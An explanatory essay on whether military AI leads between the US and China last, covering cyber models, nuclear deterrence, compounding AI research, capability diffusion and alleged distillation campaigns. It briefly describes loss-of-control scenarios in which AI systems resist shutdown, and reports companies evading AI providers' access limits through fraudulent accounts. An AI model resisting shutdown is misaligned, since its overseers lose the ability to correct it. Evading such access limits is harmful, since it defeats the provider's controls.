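# Leads in military AI: how long they last, and whether they reduce risk or only postpone it

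## What a lead in military AI is

A lead in military AI is the time a rival would need to match a capability that another state's AI systems already have. States compete for such leads, especially the United States and China. Researchers disagree about whether any state can hold a lead for long and whether the world is safer while it lasts.

In April 2026, for example, the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model so good at finding software flaws that the company let only selected organisations use it. One of them was the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence service, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and most of the others were using it to look for flaws in their own systems. In May Mike Stone of Reuters reported that the Pentagon was deploying Mythos to find and patch vulnerabilities across the US government. For a while, the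 United States could fix flaws that nobody else had the means to find. But Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that a recent open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed models by four to seven months on cyber tasks. If the same gap applied to Mythos, the Pentagon had roughly half a year before other governments could search the same code with a similar tool.

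### Models, chips and forces in the field

People use the word "lead" for at least three things. A lead in frontier models means having the most capable general AI models at a given date. A lead in compute means having more of the processing power, mostly specialised chips, that trains and runs those models. A lead in fielded systems means that armed forces have the technology in regular use, with trained people, doctrine and supply to support it.

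A state can have one of these and lack another. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, gave an example at a conference late in 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *U.S. Was Unprepared for Drone Warfare, Pentagon’s Emil Michael Says*. He claimed that the United States was six months to a year ahead of China in AI, with more data centres and better semiconductors, but admitted that the drone war in Ukraine had caught his department "flat-footed". The American stockpile had grown to about 500,000 drones, while Ukraine expected to build eight to ten million that year. Ukraine is not known for making frontier models, but it invented what it needed for the war.

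The frontier lead also belongs to companies before it belongs to any army. In February 2026 the Pentagon moved to cut off Anthropic, and in May, Stone reported, it was deploying Anthropic's Mythos while hurrying to complete the break. That same month it signed an agreement with seven AI companies to run their systems on classified networks, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *How AI-enabled Targeting Could Intensify Global Arms Competition*. Installing a model on a classified network is a step towards fielding it, but officers may not trust it, train with it or change their plans because of it. Michael said that American target selection still relied more on human-led intelligence work than on AI.

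Compute is used to build models and models are used in weapons, but a lead at one stage doesn't automatically carry over to the next. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian criticizes American debate for conflating the stages, so that a Chinese strength in one looks like a lead in all of them. She points out that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but training a frontier model also takes advanced chips and memory, and China lacks the chips. On the later stages, Foreign Affairs' *How AI Innovation Becomes Geopolitical Power* (2026) treats an American breakthrough as a short-lived advantage and argues that Washington needs a "conversion machine" to turn discoveries into security capabilities before rivals catch up.

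Sophia Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history and found that scholars tend to reject the term "arms race" for AI competition as a whole, because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a particular weapon. As a result, intelligence services that can count bombers and silos have no comparable way to measure what a rival's software can do, so two rival governments may each conclude that they are ahead.

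### A lag in months and a gap in ability

Evaluators usually estimate a lag by comparing the release dates of models with similar capabilities. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had overall capabilities similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. The time between the two releases is an estimate of the lag.

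The capability gap is how much better the leader's systems are than the rival's on the same day. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, published a chart of the best American and Chinese models on a scale where 400 points correspond to a tenfold difference in the odds of solving a task (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) (NIST, 2026). If the leader's model is 400 points ahead, it solves about 91% of the tasks that the rival's model has a 50% chance of solving, because its odds are 10 to 1 instead of 1 to 1. On harder tasks, where the rival's model succeeds 1% of the time, the leader's succeeds about 9% of the time.

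The capability gap that a given lag produces depends on how fast AI is progressing. In an invented example, if frontier models gain 400 points a year, a rival six months behind is 200 points down, and the leader's odds on any task are about three times as good. If progress speeds up to 1,600 points a year and the rival is still six months behind, the gap is 800 points and the leader's odds are 100 times as good. This is why much of the argument about leads depends on the possibility of an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI systems doing the research that improves AI.

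The size of a lead also depends on the task. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports several results for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, which NIST placed about four months behind the leading American systems. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos, developing working attacks on software flaws in 12% of attempts against Mythos's 14%. In tests by the security firm Irregular, it completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks on simulated networks at least once, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment. This comparison is rough, because Irregular's two sets of scenarios were not identical and Astra is a newer model than Mythos. Still, a commander who knew only that a rival was four months behind could not tell whether the rival's tool was nearly as good as his own or far worse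 at a given task.

### Why a shield can look like a threat

Nuclear weapons limit what a lead can do for the state that has it. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, explained how in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Deterrence means persuading an adversary that an attack would do it more harm than good. Between nuclear powers, it depends on a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate with devastating nuclear force after a nuclear attack. The number of weapons that would survive matters more than the number a state owns. So the United States spreads its warheads across silos, bombers and submarines, Russia and China also carry missiles on trucks, and Britain relies on submarines alone.

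As long as a state's rivals can retaliate with nuclear weapons, other kinds of superiority give it only limited power over them. Winter-Levy notes that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States still cannot push Russia far on any issue Russia cares about enough to risk nuclear escalation. A state that could block its rivals' retaliation would not face this limit, and it might have a decisive strategic advantage, meaning superiority large enough to impose its will on all others.

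An attacker could try to prevent retaliation by destroying the rival's weapons before launch (a disarming first strike), by breaking the communications that carry the launch order, or by shooting down whatever the rival fires in reply. A missile shield does the last of these, which is why a rival fears it even though it harms nobody by itself. If a state with 300 warheads attacks with all of them against a shield that stops nine in ten, 30 get through, enough to wreck a country. If the shield's owner strikes first and destroys nine-tenths of the arsenal, only 30 warheads remain for the reply, and three get through. The difference would probably be larger in practice, because 300 warheads would overwhelm a real shield more than 30 would. The shield therefore helps its owner most if the owner strikes first, whatever its builders intended. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*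 (Pimpale 2026) says that the stronger the missile defence, the less thorough the first strike has to be.

Winter-Levy described two schools of thought on nuclear deterrence. Most academic theorists think the relative numbers hardly matter as long as some warheads are sure to arrive, since the prospect of even three landing on its cities would probably stop a country from starting a war. The other school, called damage limitation, has long shaped American policy, and its adherents see an enormous difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. Chinese and Russian planners cannot count on people from the first school being in charge in Washington during a crisis.

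The planner therefore responds to what the shield could do. He can ask for more missiles and decoys, or for launch on warning, which means firing when sensors report an attack, before any warhead has landed. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make another less safe, and the other reacts.

Cyber defence has the same problem, because a list of unpatched flaws is as useful to attackers as to defenders. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Alexander Martin, 2026) reported that Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security, named Mythos in September 2026 as a sign of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities, though he did not allege that anyone had used it against China. His worry had some basis, because the NSA had begun with its own systems and had since started exploring the model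 for offensive operations, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*, which relied on a Financial Times report.

### The risks, and what it means to reduce them

Nuclear risk here means the chance of nuclear war, whether deliberate or accidental. A government might start one deliberately because it believes it can disarm its rival, because it is losing a conventional war, or because it expects to be weaker later and would rather fight now (preventive war). Accidental war starts from a false alarm, a technical fault or a launch that no leader ordered. The standard example of a false alarm is from 1983, when Soviet satellites registered sunlight on clouds as a missile and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, used his own judgement and reported a malfunction. The Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb* calls Soviet retaliation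 "almost certain" had he passed the alert on, though that is a guess, since Soviet leaders never had to decide.

AI risk covers two dangers. One is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop the AI systems they have built. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) considers the extreme version, in which systems far more intelligent than humans pursue goals nobody meant to give them and resist any attempt to switch them off. It treats this as uncertain but serious enough to shape policy. A less extreme version does not require superintelligence. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that earlier military inventions changed what armies could do, whereas AI increasingly influences what they decide to do, so commanders may gradually hand over decisions about war.

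The other danger is misuse, the deliberate use of AI to do harm. Patricia Kim, in Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years?*, worries most about terrorist groups and rogue states, which have less to lose than the great powers and don't need a material like enriched uranium to misuse AI.

Nuclear risk and AI risk overlap. For example, an AI system that falsely reports an attack raises the risk of nuclear war. In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents pledged to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. The pledge covers the decision itself, but it doesn't limit how much AI may shape the information behind it or set a minimum time for making it.

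A lead in military AI reduces a risk if it makes the catastrophe less likely ever to happen, even after the lead is gone. It only postpones the risk if the danger returns at its old size once the rival catches up. A flaw that the Pentagon patched in May 2026 stays patched when other states have their own equivalent of Mythos, so that part of the benefit outlasts the lead. A shield that works only until the rival builds more missiles gives no lasting protection, and may leave the world with more missiles. Delay can still be worthwhile because people may use the time to make AI systems safer or negotiate a treaty, but it reduces the risk only if they achieve something lasting.

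Writers hold four views about how long a lead in military AI would last and what it would do. Some think a state can keep its lead and that a large enough lead would be decisive. Others expect rivals to catch up soon. Ryan Hass of Brookings, for example, foresees American and Chinese developers running side by side, neither with a decisive edge. Qian quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who values a lead for the "breathing room" it would give democracies to slow down. Rendall and colleagues argue that pursuing a lead itself makes war and accidents more likely, which is compatible with expecting rivals to catch up quickly. Much of the disagreement is over questions that evidence can at least narrow: how long past military leads lasted and what their holders did with them, how far Chinese models trail American ones, how fast armed forces put AI into service, whether a few months'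 head start in cyber defence has any lasting effect, and whether AI could make missile defence work against a nuclear power or find that power's hidden forces.

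## The view that a lead can be kept and would be decisive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He meant technological and other advantages that would be enough for "complete world domination" (quoted in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, 2025). Later writers applied the term to the competition between the United States and China.

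People who hold this view claim that a lead in AI can grow, because AI speeds up the research that improves AI, and that a large enough lead would let its holder defeat any rival while suffering little harm itself. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call this combination the dominance doctrine. They point out that it also requires the winner to be able to control the AI it has built.

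### Aschenbrenner, Amodei and official policy

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the idea to states in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a 2024 essay from *Situational Awareness*. He starts with the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery. But he estimates that the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead, with guided bombs, early stealth aircraft and better sensors and tank sights. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and over 3,000 tanks.

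Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could open a gap of that size within a few years. Billions of automated scientists and engineers might make a century of military advances in less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could be as large an advantage as the coalition's lead of decades. If AI improves fast enough, a lead of months might be enough, because systems could go from roughly human-level to far superhuman in that time. He also expects the leader to be able to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could use them.

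The Gulf War is a weaker precedent than he suggests. The coalition's weapons were already in service, with trained crews, whereas a state that had just built a superintelligence would have the software but still only its existing army. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons.

Aschenbrenner thought the United States could lose its lead, because China could make good enough chips on older equipment, build power stations faster and, unless American laboratories tightened their security, steal whatever else it needed. The most valuable thing to steal would be a model's weights, its trained parameters, since a thief who has them can skip the training. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that nobody is likely to get far ahead if well-funded states can't be stopped from stealing weights and are skilled enough to use and improve them.

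In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei proposed an "entente strategy" for making a short lead last. A coalition of democracies would secure the supply chain for AI, build quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and the machines that make them. It would use the resulting military superiority as a stick, and offer a share in AI's benefits as a carrot to any country that supported its aims. As more countries joined, the holdouts would become isolated and eventually decide they were better off taking the same bargain, so the lead would last because rivals had stopped competing.

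Amodei hoped that this could produce an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union collapsed and democracies had no serious opponent. He called it very difficult to achieve. In the same essay, he recalled that American policymakers once expected trade to make China more liberal, which didn't happen. That plan was also meant to make the advantage of the 1990s permanent, and it rested on a similar belief that a rival would see the benefits of joining.

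Amodei restated the proposal in June 2026 in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He imagines a data centre as a country of 100 million geniuses, with 10 million each working on military strategy, weapons research, making drones, and so on. He writes that a nation three years behind in AI might be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He wants tighter export controls on chips and calls two bills then before Congress, MATCH and OVERWATCH, a good first step. He would still like the whole world to join the coalition eventually.

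The US government also talks about dominance, but usually in a looser sense. An executive order that President Trump signed in January 2025 made it national policy to sustain and enhance America's "global AI dominance", for the sake of prosperity as well as security. A country could dominate in this sense by selling most of the world's AI, even if its rivals were only a few months behind. Amodei objects to treating AI as trade policy, in which the aim is to spread one's own technology around the world, and compares it to nuclear weapons, which nobody wants to export.

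### How a fixed lag can become a widening gap

According to the dominance doctrine, AI systems would first take over most AI research, so the number and talent of human researchers would no longer limit its pace. The leader's systems would be better researchers than the rival's, so the leader would improve faster. Amadori and colleagues explain that if chips or electricity became the new limit, proponents expect AI to help by designing better chips and speeding up their production.

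The leader would then use the same systems to develop weapons. These could include coordinated drone swarms, cyberattacks that disable an opponent's means of retaliation, new biological weapons, and "fog-of-war machines" that make battlefield information untrustworthy. Finally, once robots can do factory work, they can build more robots and factories. Aschenbrenner thinks the leader's economy might grow by tens of percent a year, and he pictures millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones.

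Even a lead of months could matter a great deal. If AI capability doubles every *d* months and a rival lags by *L* months, the leader's systems are 2^(L/d) times as capable as the rival's on the same day.

| Lag | Doubling every 12 months | Every 4 months | Every 2 months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.1 times | 1.4 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| 6 months | 1.4 times | 2.8 times | 8 times | 64 times |
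| 24 months | 4 times | 64 times | 4,096 times | about 17 million times |

If capability doubles at a steady rate and a rival stays the same number of months behind, the ratio between the leader's capability and the rival's stays constant. With a doubling time of four months and a lead of six months, the leader is 2.8 times as capable as the rival this year and will be 2.8 times as capable next year. The ratio grows only while the doubling time is getting shorter, because the leader reaches the faster phase first.

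Suppose two states each double their AI capability every four months until AI takes over the research, and every month after that. One state reaches that point six months before the other, when its capability is 2.8 times its rival's. Over the next six months it doubles six times while its rival doubles one and a half times, so its capability grows to 64 times its rival's, even though the rival is still six months behind.

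Then the rival also makes the switch, and the factor stops growing. If the leader later runs short of chips or ideas and its progress stalls, the rival reaches the same level six months later and the gap closes. The leader therefore has to use its advantage while it lasts, for example by crippling the rival's AI programme or forcing the rival into an agreement. A leader that only continued its research could lose the advantage even if it made no mistakes.

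The measure is also a simplification, because capability isn't a single quantity. A 64-fold lead on a benchmark is not a 64-fold lead in military power. A system that finds software flaws 64 times faster than another may find only slightly more of them if both eventually find most of the flaws. In other cases a small difference in capability could matter a great deal, for instance if it lets only one side read the other's orders.

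Sceptics have long replied that no country has ever pulled far enough ahead of all the others. The Industrial Revolution gave a few nations enormous power, but they kept each other in check. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo 2019, AI Impacts) sets out this view before disagreeing with it. On the sceptics' account, progress spreads through trade and theft, and weaker states form coalitions against the strongest, so a single project would have to out-invent the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo answered that a superintelligence could do that. The title also makes a stronger claim, that a decisive lead doesn't require a sudden jump in AI. The arithmetic above partly supports this, since a lead of ordinary length gives a larger advantage when progress is faster. But progress has to be much faster, because even a two-year lead gives only a factor of 64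 at a four-month doubling.

### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought develops a version of the argument that doesn't require the leading country to attack anyone. He asks whether its economy could grow so large that other countries' economies would no longer matter.

In recent history economies have grown roughly exponentially. If two countries grow at the same rate, the ratio between them stays the same forever. Davidson argues that this would change once AI and robots could do nearly all mental and physical work. A country could then spend its output on more labour, which would produce more output, which would buy more labour, and growth would keep accelerating. He models this as

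Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is the time that has passed and k is a constant. In this equation, the growth rate is proportional to the size of the economy, so bigger economies grow faster.

Suppose two invented countries start with outputs of 20 and 10, with k at 1/800 and time in years. After 20 years they produce 40 and about 13, after 30 years 80 and 16, and after 36 years 200 and about 18. The larger country's output has gone from twice the smaller's to about eleven times, though both followed the same equation. The equation can't hold until year 40, when it would give the larger country infinite output. Davidson expects growth to stop at the limits of technology, when the others could begin to catch up.

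Most economists don't expect AI to accelerate growth this much, as Davidson acknowledges, and the model also leaves out trade. If countries trade, the whole trading bloc grows as a unit. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so if it went alone, a bloc of all the other countries could outgrow it. A country that wants to outgrow everyone needs more than half of world output before it starts. Davidson thinks the leader in AI could plausibly reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose about eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

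No country makes everything it needs, and advanced chips depend on firms around the world. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third. He thinks the leading country might accept that, because with output doubling at least once a year it would soon recover, and because threatening to end trade would help it negotiate better terms.

The objection that worries Davidson most is that other countries would copy the new technology. A follower can buy a robot and take it apart instead of making each discovery itself. Davidson also doubts that the leader would try hard enough to prevent this. American AI companies would earn a great deal by advising, say, German engineers on how to build robots in German factories, and the robots would then be in Germany. To stop this, the US government would have to forbid such sales against the wishes of its own companies,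 which would make the country poorer for a time.

In *could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, the LessWrong discussion of the essay, a commenter replies to this that leaks would mostly stop once AI did the research, because no human would know the important secrets, so no human could sell them or be recruited as a spy. This seems right about laboratories, if the AI systems are loyal and secure. But it doesn't apply to the robots in Germany, because products have to leave the laboratory to be useful.

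Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading, and he doesn't know whether it would make that effort. He thinks the most likely candidate is a bloc of the United States and its allies that extends today's chip controls. A country that came close to outgrowing the world could then make its position permanent by claiming the energy and materials of the solar system, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. He deliberately leaves military responses out of the model. That is a serious omission for a lead in military AI, because a nuclear-armed state would have years of warning from economic statistics that it was about to become irrelevant.

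### Whether AI research already feeds on itself

The compounding argument depends on AI speeding up AI research by a large factor, and there is now some evidence of how far this has gone. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that in four years models had gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. In September Anthropic reported that its model Claude had "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models for these ratings and has a commercial interest in the result, so the trend is more informative than the exact figure.

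How much AI speeds up research depends on how long the remaining work takes. If writing code takes up half of a research team's time and AI makes it instantaneous, the team works at most twice as fast, because the other half takes as long as before. To make the team ten times faster, AI would have to remove nine-tenths of the work. By the same reasoning, if the 26% of the work that Claude led had taken no time, and if shares of work match shares of time, Anthropic's research would have gone about a third faster. This estimate could be too low, since Claude also helps with much of the rest, or too high, since experiments need computing time however quickly someone writes the code for them.

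The compounding argument requires progress to speed up, and by one measure it has. METR, an organisation that tests how well AI systems work on their own, measures the length of the tasks they can complete. Amadori and colleagues cite its early finding that this length doubled about every seven months. METR's January 2026 update put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, and later readings by Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute were closer to four months. But companies also bought far more chips and hired more people during those years, which would have shortened the doubling time too. If task length doubles every four months, a rival six months behind has systems that can manage tasks about a third as long as the leader's. That gap is useful to the leader but far smaller than the one between marines and swordsmen.

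In a pitch to investors, which Amadori and colleagues quote from TechCrunch, Anthropic claimed that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in later cycles. But in 2026, China's GLM-5.3 was only about four months behind. That is a sixth of the two-year lead that Aschenbrenner calls healthy and a ninth of the three years in Amodei's comparison. The forecast could still come true, since it was about later generations.

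### Factories, tests and the meaning of decisive

The later steps of the mechanism are slower than the first because weapons have to be physically built. In a calculation about whether a single company could outgrow the world, Davidson estimates that after AI can do all human work, the world's stock of machines and factories might double about once a year. He has since said that growth could be faster if AI software improves sharply first. With a one-year doubling, a rival six months behind has a factory base about 70% as large as the leader's. If the economy grows by 30% a year, which fits Aschenbrenner's "10s of percent", the rival's output is nearly 90% of the leader's. Neither gap looks decisive in ships, missiles or interceptors, though the same six months could mean a factor of 64 in software.

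Some writers think the factory problem is overstated. An article in Small Wars Journal points out that Ukraine produces eight million drones a year with an economy 1/125 the size of America's, so a mobilised United States could build hundreds of millions without superintelligence. This is a fair point about capacity, but the United States already had the money and factories for a far larger stockpile than the one Emil Michael described. It had not decided to buy the extra drones and lacked experience using them, and a better AI model would not fix either problem by itself. The point about capacity also applies to China, which could mobilise its own factories.

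Testing takes time too. Amodei expects AI to produce so many new drugs that they will overwhelm the regulatory system unless governments reform it. A typical drug takes seven to eight years to get through that system. A general can accept more risk than a drug regulator, but a government won't rely on an interceptor to defend its cities until someone has fired it at real targets, and a simulation can be wrong in ways that only a real test reveals.

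This makes the routes that need little hardware the most important for anyone who thinks a lead of months could be decisive. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Pimpale suggests judging each proposed route by the materials it needs, how long someone would have to control the AI to carry it out, and what could counter it. Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium or plutonium and biological weapons require a laboratory, but a cyberweapon requires only a computer. Aschenbrenner seems to see this too. When he argues that months might be enough, he first mentions hacking that could shut down an opponent's military, then drone swarms and new bioweapons, which both need at least some production.

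Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* uses the term "wonder-weapons" for inventions that might immediately decide a war, and notes that their nature is unpredictable almost by definition. This part of the case is hard to refute, because nobody can rule out an invention no one has thought of yet. But it is also a poor basis for planning, because a government can't work out how long a lead it needs for a weapon it can't describe.

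Another objection is that the leading state may not be able to control the AI it builds. Max Tegmark, in *The Hopium Wars*, a reply to Amodei's entente proposal, wrote that if the United States and China race to build AI as capable as humans, "the only winners will be machines". He may be wrong, but the objection bears on whether a lead would be decisive, because a state that can't direct its superintelligence gets no military advantage from it, however far behind its rivals are.

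Even if the leader controls its AI and has had time to build the weapons, its rivals' ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons would still limit what it could do. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) works out those limits. It accepts that the leader might win any conventional war. The leader could fight in smaller countries with much less fear of defeat, so there might be more such wars. If China led, for example, the United States could probably not use nuclear threats to stop Chinese expansion in the South China Sea, because Americans would not risk their own cities for that, but it could still deter an invasion of its own territory. The country that lost the race would no longer have "the power to police the globe" but could still defend itself. That would be a large change in world politics, and many governments would sacrifice a lot to gain from it rather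 than lose, but it falls well short of what Bostrom meant by a decisive strategic advantage.

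## The view that rivals soon catch up

Many researchers doubt that any state could get far enough ahead in AI to dominate the others, because rivals tend to match a new capability within months. Kyle Dotterrer, an Army captain and research scientist at West Point, makes this argument about military AI for the Modern War Institute. He compares AI with nuclear weapons. The physics of fission has been in textbooks for most of a century, yet only nine countries have nuclear weapons, because enriched uranium is scarce and governments can keep it from others. AI needs chips, but companies sell them around the world and the supply keeps growing. AI laboratories have also published their training methods as well as general principles, so rivals have more detail to work from than in earlier arms races. Dotterrer calls this "idea fluidity". He concludes that the advantage will go to whoever puts a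 new capability into service fastest, wherever it was discovered.

AI differs from uranium only in degree, since few firms can make the most advanced chips. Dotterrer himself writes that even if the recipe is free, "every organization still needs its own kitchen". He claims that secrecy won't hold back a rival that already has chips and engineers.

### How a capability spreads

Published research is the oldest channel through which rivals catch up. In 2017 Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, in a public paper, and any laboratory could then build one. But companies have become more secretive. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Pilz, Heim and Brown note that OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. They expected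 new methods to spread mainly through leaks, independent invention and employees changing firms.

A company that releases an open-weight model can't take it back, and an army can run the model on its own computers without anyone's permission. In March 2023 the weights of Meta's LLaMA leaked, and within weeks outside developers had made versions that followed instructions, handled images or needed less memory. A Google engineer wrote in a memo, which also leaked, "We have no moat, and neither does OpenAI." Chinese companies now release open-weight models too. US government evaluators judged Z.ai's GLM-5.3 the open-weight model with the greatest cyber capability so far, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial*.

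Researchers carry know-how that never gets into a paper. The law professor Gilad Abiri reports in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) that 47% of top AI researchers in 2022 had been undergraduates in China. He points out that a confidentiality agreement can stop people from passing on a particular secret, but not from using skills they learned on the job. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. Dotterrer cites an analysis of R1's roughly 200 authors, which found that nearly all had studied at Chinese universities and almost half had studied nowhere else. Many of the others had presumably learned something abroad, but China evidently no longer depends on researchers coming home.

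A rival can sometimes catch up just by knowing that something works. In September 2024 OpenAI showed with its o1 model that an AI trained to reason at length before answering did much better at mathematics and programming. OpenAI hid the reasoning and kept the method secret, but DeepSeek's R1 performed about as well four months later. A laboratory that knows a goal is reachable can commit its budget to reaching it. However, DeepSeek may have had more than that knowledge. Just Security reports that OpenAI told a committee of the House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had got around its access limits to collect its models' outputs. Outsiders can't tell how much those outputs contributed to R1, if at all.

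A rival would catch up even faster by stealing a model's weights. *Against racing to AGI* uses a five-level scale of security, on which a company at the top level could withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. It puts the leading AI companies at level two or three and says a few months of quick fixes would be unlikely to get them to level four. The closest documented case is less serious than a theft of weights. In 2023 an intruder at OpenAI obtained internal details about how the company developed its AI.

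### Distillation and the accusations of 2026

To distil a rival's model, a company sends it a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Answers that include the reasoning are the most useful, because a model trained only on final answers has to learn the method without being shown it. The company can also use the stronger model to grade the weaker one's attempts. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, and nobody objects to that, but secretly distilling a competitor's model is disputed.

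In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its model Claude. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers, who spread the requests over many accounts and replaced any that Anthropic banned. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax reportedly switched nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. If that is right, rivals can start copying a model within a day of its release.

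Anthropic later named seven Chinese companies and attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, according to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026). It traced 12.1 million exchanges to DeepSeek in two weeks of July, up from about 150,000 in the February report. In September the NSA and other American agencies accused six Chinese firms of the same practice.

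Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, an article in China's state-run Global Times, Chen and Zhang (2026) quote Tian Feng, former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. He called the accusations a "kick away the ladder" tactic and said that the whole industry uses distillation. Tian is not a neutral source, since SenseTime is one of the seven companies Anthropic later named. But Fortune (2026) also raised the question of where standard industry practice begins.

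Anthropic isn't neutral either. It says it identified the companies from network addresses, account data and, in some cases, what other firms had seen, but no independent party has published the records. It also claims that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, which helps its long-standing case for chip controls. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't measure how much distillation contributes to China's AI sector. The number of exchanges indicates how hard a company tried to copy a model, but measuring how much it gained would require training the same model with and without the copied data.

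The answer affects how long a lead can last. If Anthropic is right, Chinese companies are following closely because American ones are unintentionally helping them, and stopping the copying would lengthen the lead. If Tian is right, stopping it would change little.

### Why falling costs help the leader too

Even if nobody leaked or copied anything, capabilities would still spread, because training gets cheaper. In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train a program that classified the images in a standard test with 93% accuracy. By 2021 it cost about $5. Pilz and colleagues describe this with a simple model:

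p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the money a developer spends on training, f_h converts the money into computation, f_a converts the computation into performance, and p is the performance of the finished AI. Better chips improve f_h and better algorithms improve f_a.

These improvements have two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more developers can afford it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance each year, which also helps the leader. In the paper's example, a large investor, a company with a moderate budget and an individual all start out unable to build an AI with "Capability X". As training gets cheaper, the large investor gets there first, then the company and finally the individual. By then the large investor has moved far beyond X. The same developer can therefore keep getting new capabilities first, even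 though everyone eventually gets each one.

The model allows a rough estimate of how long X stays exclusive, though the paper doesn't calculate one. If the cost of a given performance halves every *H* months and the leader spends *R* times as much as the follower, the follower reaches X about *H* × log₂(*R*) months after the leader. The paper cites estimates that computing power per dollar doubles about every two years and that the computation needed for image recognition halves every nine months. Together these make the cost halve about every six and a half months, which fits the fall from $1,000 to $5.

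| Follower's budget | Time until the follower reaches X |
|---|---|
| Same as the leader's | None |
| Half | 6.5 months |
| A tenth | 22 months |
| A hundredth | 43 months |

According to Abiri, private investors put $109 billion into American AI in 2024 and $9.3 billion into Chinese AI. If training budgets differed by the same factor, China would be almost two years behind. But GLM-5.3 was only about four months behind. Either training budgets differ much less than private investment does, or China keeps up in large part through the other channels.

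The estimate assumes that budgets stay the same and that everyone benefits equally from new methods. Pilz and colleagues point out that leaders have raised their spending faster than others. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million to train, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million. Each time the leader doubles its budget and the follower doesn't, the lag grows by six and a half months. Keeping algorithms secret also lengthens the lag.

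How much the lag matters depends on the task. Some tasks have a ceiling on performance. For example, programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so the leader can barely improve and everyone else catches up. In a direct contest, however, a small advantage can bring most of the reward. The paper gives financial trading and lawsuits as examples, and a fight between two drones would presumably be similar. A six-month lead might therefore matter little for spotting tanks in clear photographs but a great deal in air combat.

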